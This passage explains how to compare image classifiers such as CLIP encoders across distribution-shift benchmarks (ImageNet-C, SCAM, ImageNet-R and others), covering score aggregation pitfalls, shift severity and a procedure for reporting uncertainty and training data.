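Standardising the scores on each benchmark stops ImageNet-A from dominating the ranking just because its scores are widely spread, but it also magnifies meaningless differences. The four generative models that Kisel and colleagues tested were within 0.3 points of each other on easy multiple-choice questions and up to 32 points apart on the full list of classes. Standardising would give both spreads the same influence. Adding a model to the comparison also changes the standardised scores of the others.

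Averaging ranks has similar drawbacks. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 ranks ahead of the LAION version on four of the six shifted test sets, but one of those wins is a 0.4-point lead on ImageNet-R that could be due to chance. Averaging ranks gives that lead the same weight as the OpenAI model's 22-point loss on SCAM.

A weighted average makes sense when the weights match the mix of images the model will have to classify. The evaluator should choose the weights before looking at the results, because when models have different strengths, an evaluator can almost always favour one of them by adjusting the weights afterwards.

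### Mild and severe versions of the same shift

Even a single kind of shift can produce more than one ranking. In this invented example, two models classify photographs blurred at five strengths.

| Model | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| F | 70% | 66% | 62% | 58% | 54% | 62% |

F has the higher average, but E is the better choice for slightly blurred photographs. ImageNet-C also averages over five levels of severity, so its overall score doesn't show whether a model handles mild damage or severe damage well.

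*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think under Different Degrees of Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that a model's robustness at one strength of shift does not reliably predict its robustness at another. It also finds that large pretrained models such as CLIP can be sensitive to very small shifts in a new task. Benchmarks with only one degree of shift can therefore make a model look more or less robust than it would over the whole range.

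Similarly, in the SCAM results, typed words usually mislead contrastive encoders more than handwritten words do. The typed version is therefore roughly a stronger form of the same attack, although the writing also looks different.

| Encoder and training data | Handwritten word (%) | Typed word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, MetaCLIP's full web collection | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ViT-L-14, unfiltered CommonPool | 74.7 | 68.6 |

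The MetaCLIP encoder leads the CommonPool encoder by five points with handwritten words and trails it by ten with typed ones. Both differences exceed their margins of error, so anyone concerned about printed signs as well as handwritten notes would need both results.

### A procedure for comparing models

1. **Group related test sets.** ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's drawings can form a group for renditions, and SCAM, PAINT and RTA-100 a group for misleading text. ImageNet-C and real blurred photographs belong together, as do ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet if the purpose is to test new photographs. ImageNet-A and CounterAnimal are best kept separate because their makers selected images using one model's errors. The evaluator should average only within a group, and should first check that its members rank the models in a similar order.

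2. **Report a profile.** Each model gets one score per group, next to its clean accuracy, with separate scores for mild and severe versions where they exist. A profile often narrows the choice without any weights. Among the six LAION-2B encoders, ViT-bigG-14 has the highest score on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and only ViT-B-32 beats it on SCAM. On those four sets, the other four encoders have no advantage in accuracy under any weighting. ViT-B-32 leads by four points on handwritten words and trails by about 15 on renditions, so it would be the better choice only if misleading notes were a much more common problem than drawings, or if the larger encoder were too expensive to run.

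3. **Give the uncertainty of the ranking as well as of the scores.** The evaluator can draw a new sample of the test images at random, with repeats allowed, rank the models on it, and do this 1,000 times. Using the same sampled images for every model keeps the comparison paired. If a model comes first in 550 of the 1,000 samples and second in the rest, the honest result is a tie. When several photographs show the same object, the evaluator should sample objects instead of photographs. For a rank correlation, the number of models matters more than the number of images, and it should be in the report.

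4. **State the training data.** For each model, this means the source of the images, how the developer filtered them, how many the model saw in training, and whether it was fine-tuned on ImageNet. Without these details, a reader of the ten-encoder comparison would probably conclude that better ImageNet accuracy makes an encoder easier to mislead, when the amount of training accounts for most of the pattern. If the developer keeps the data secret, the report should say so next to the scores.
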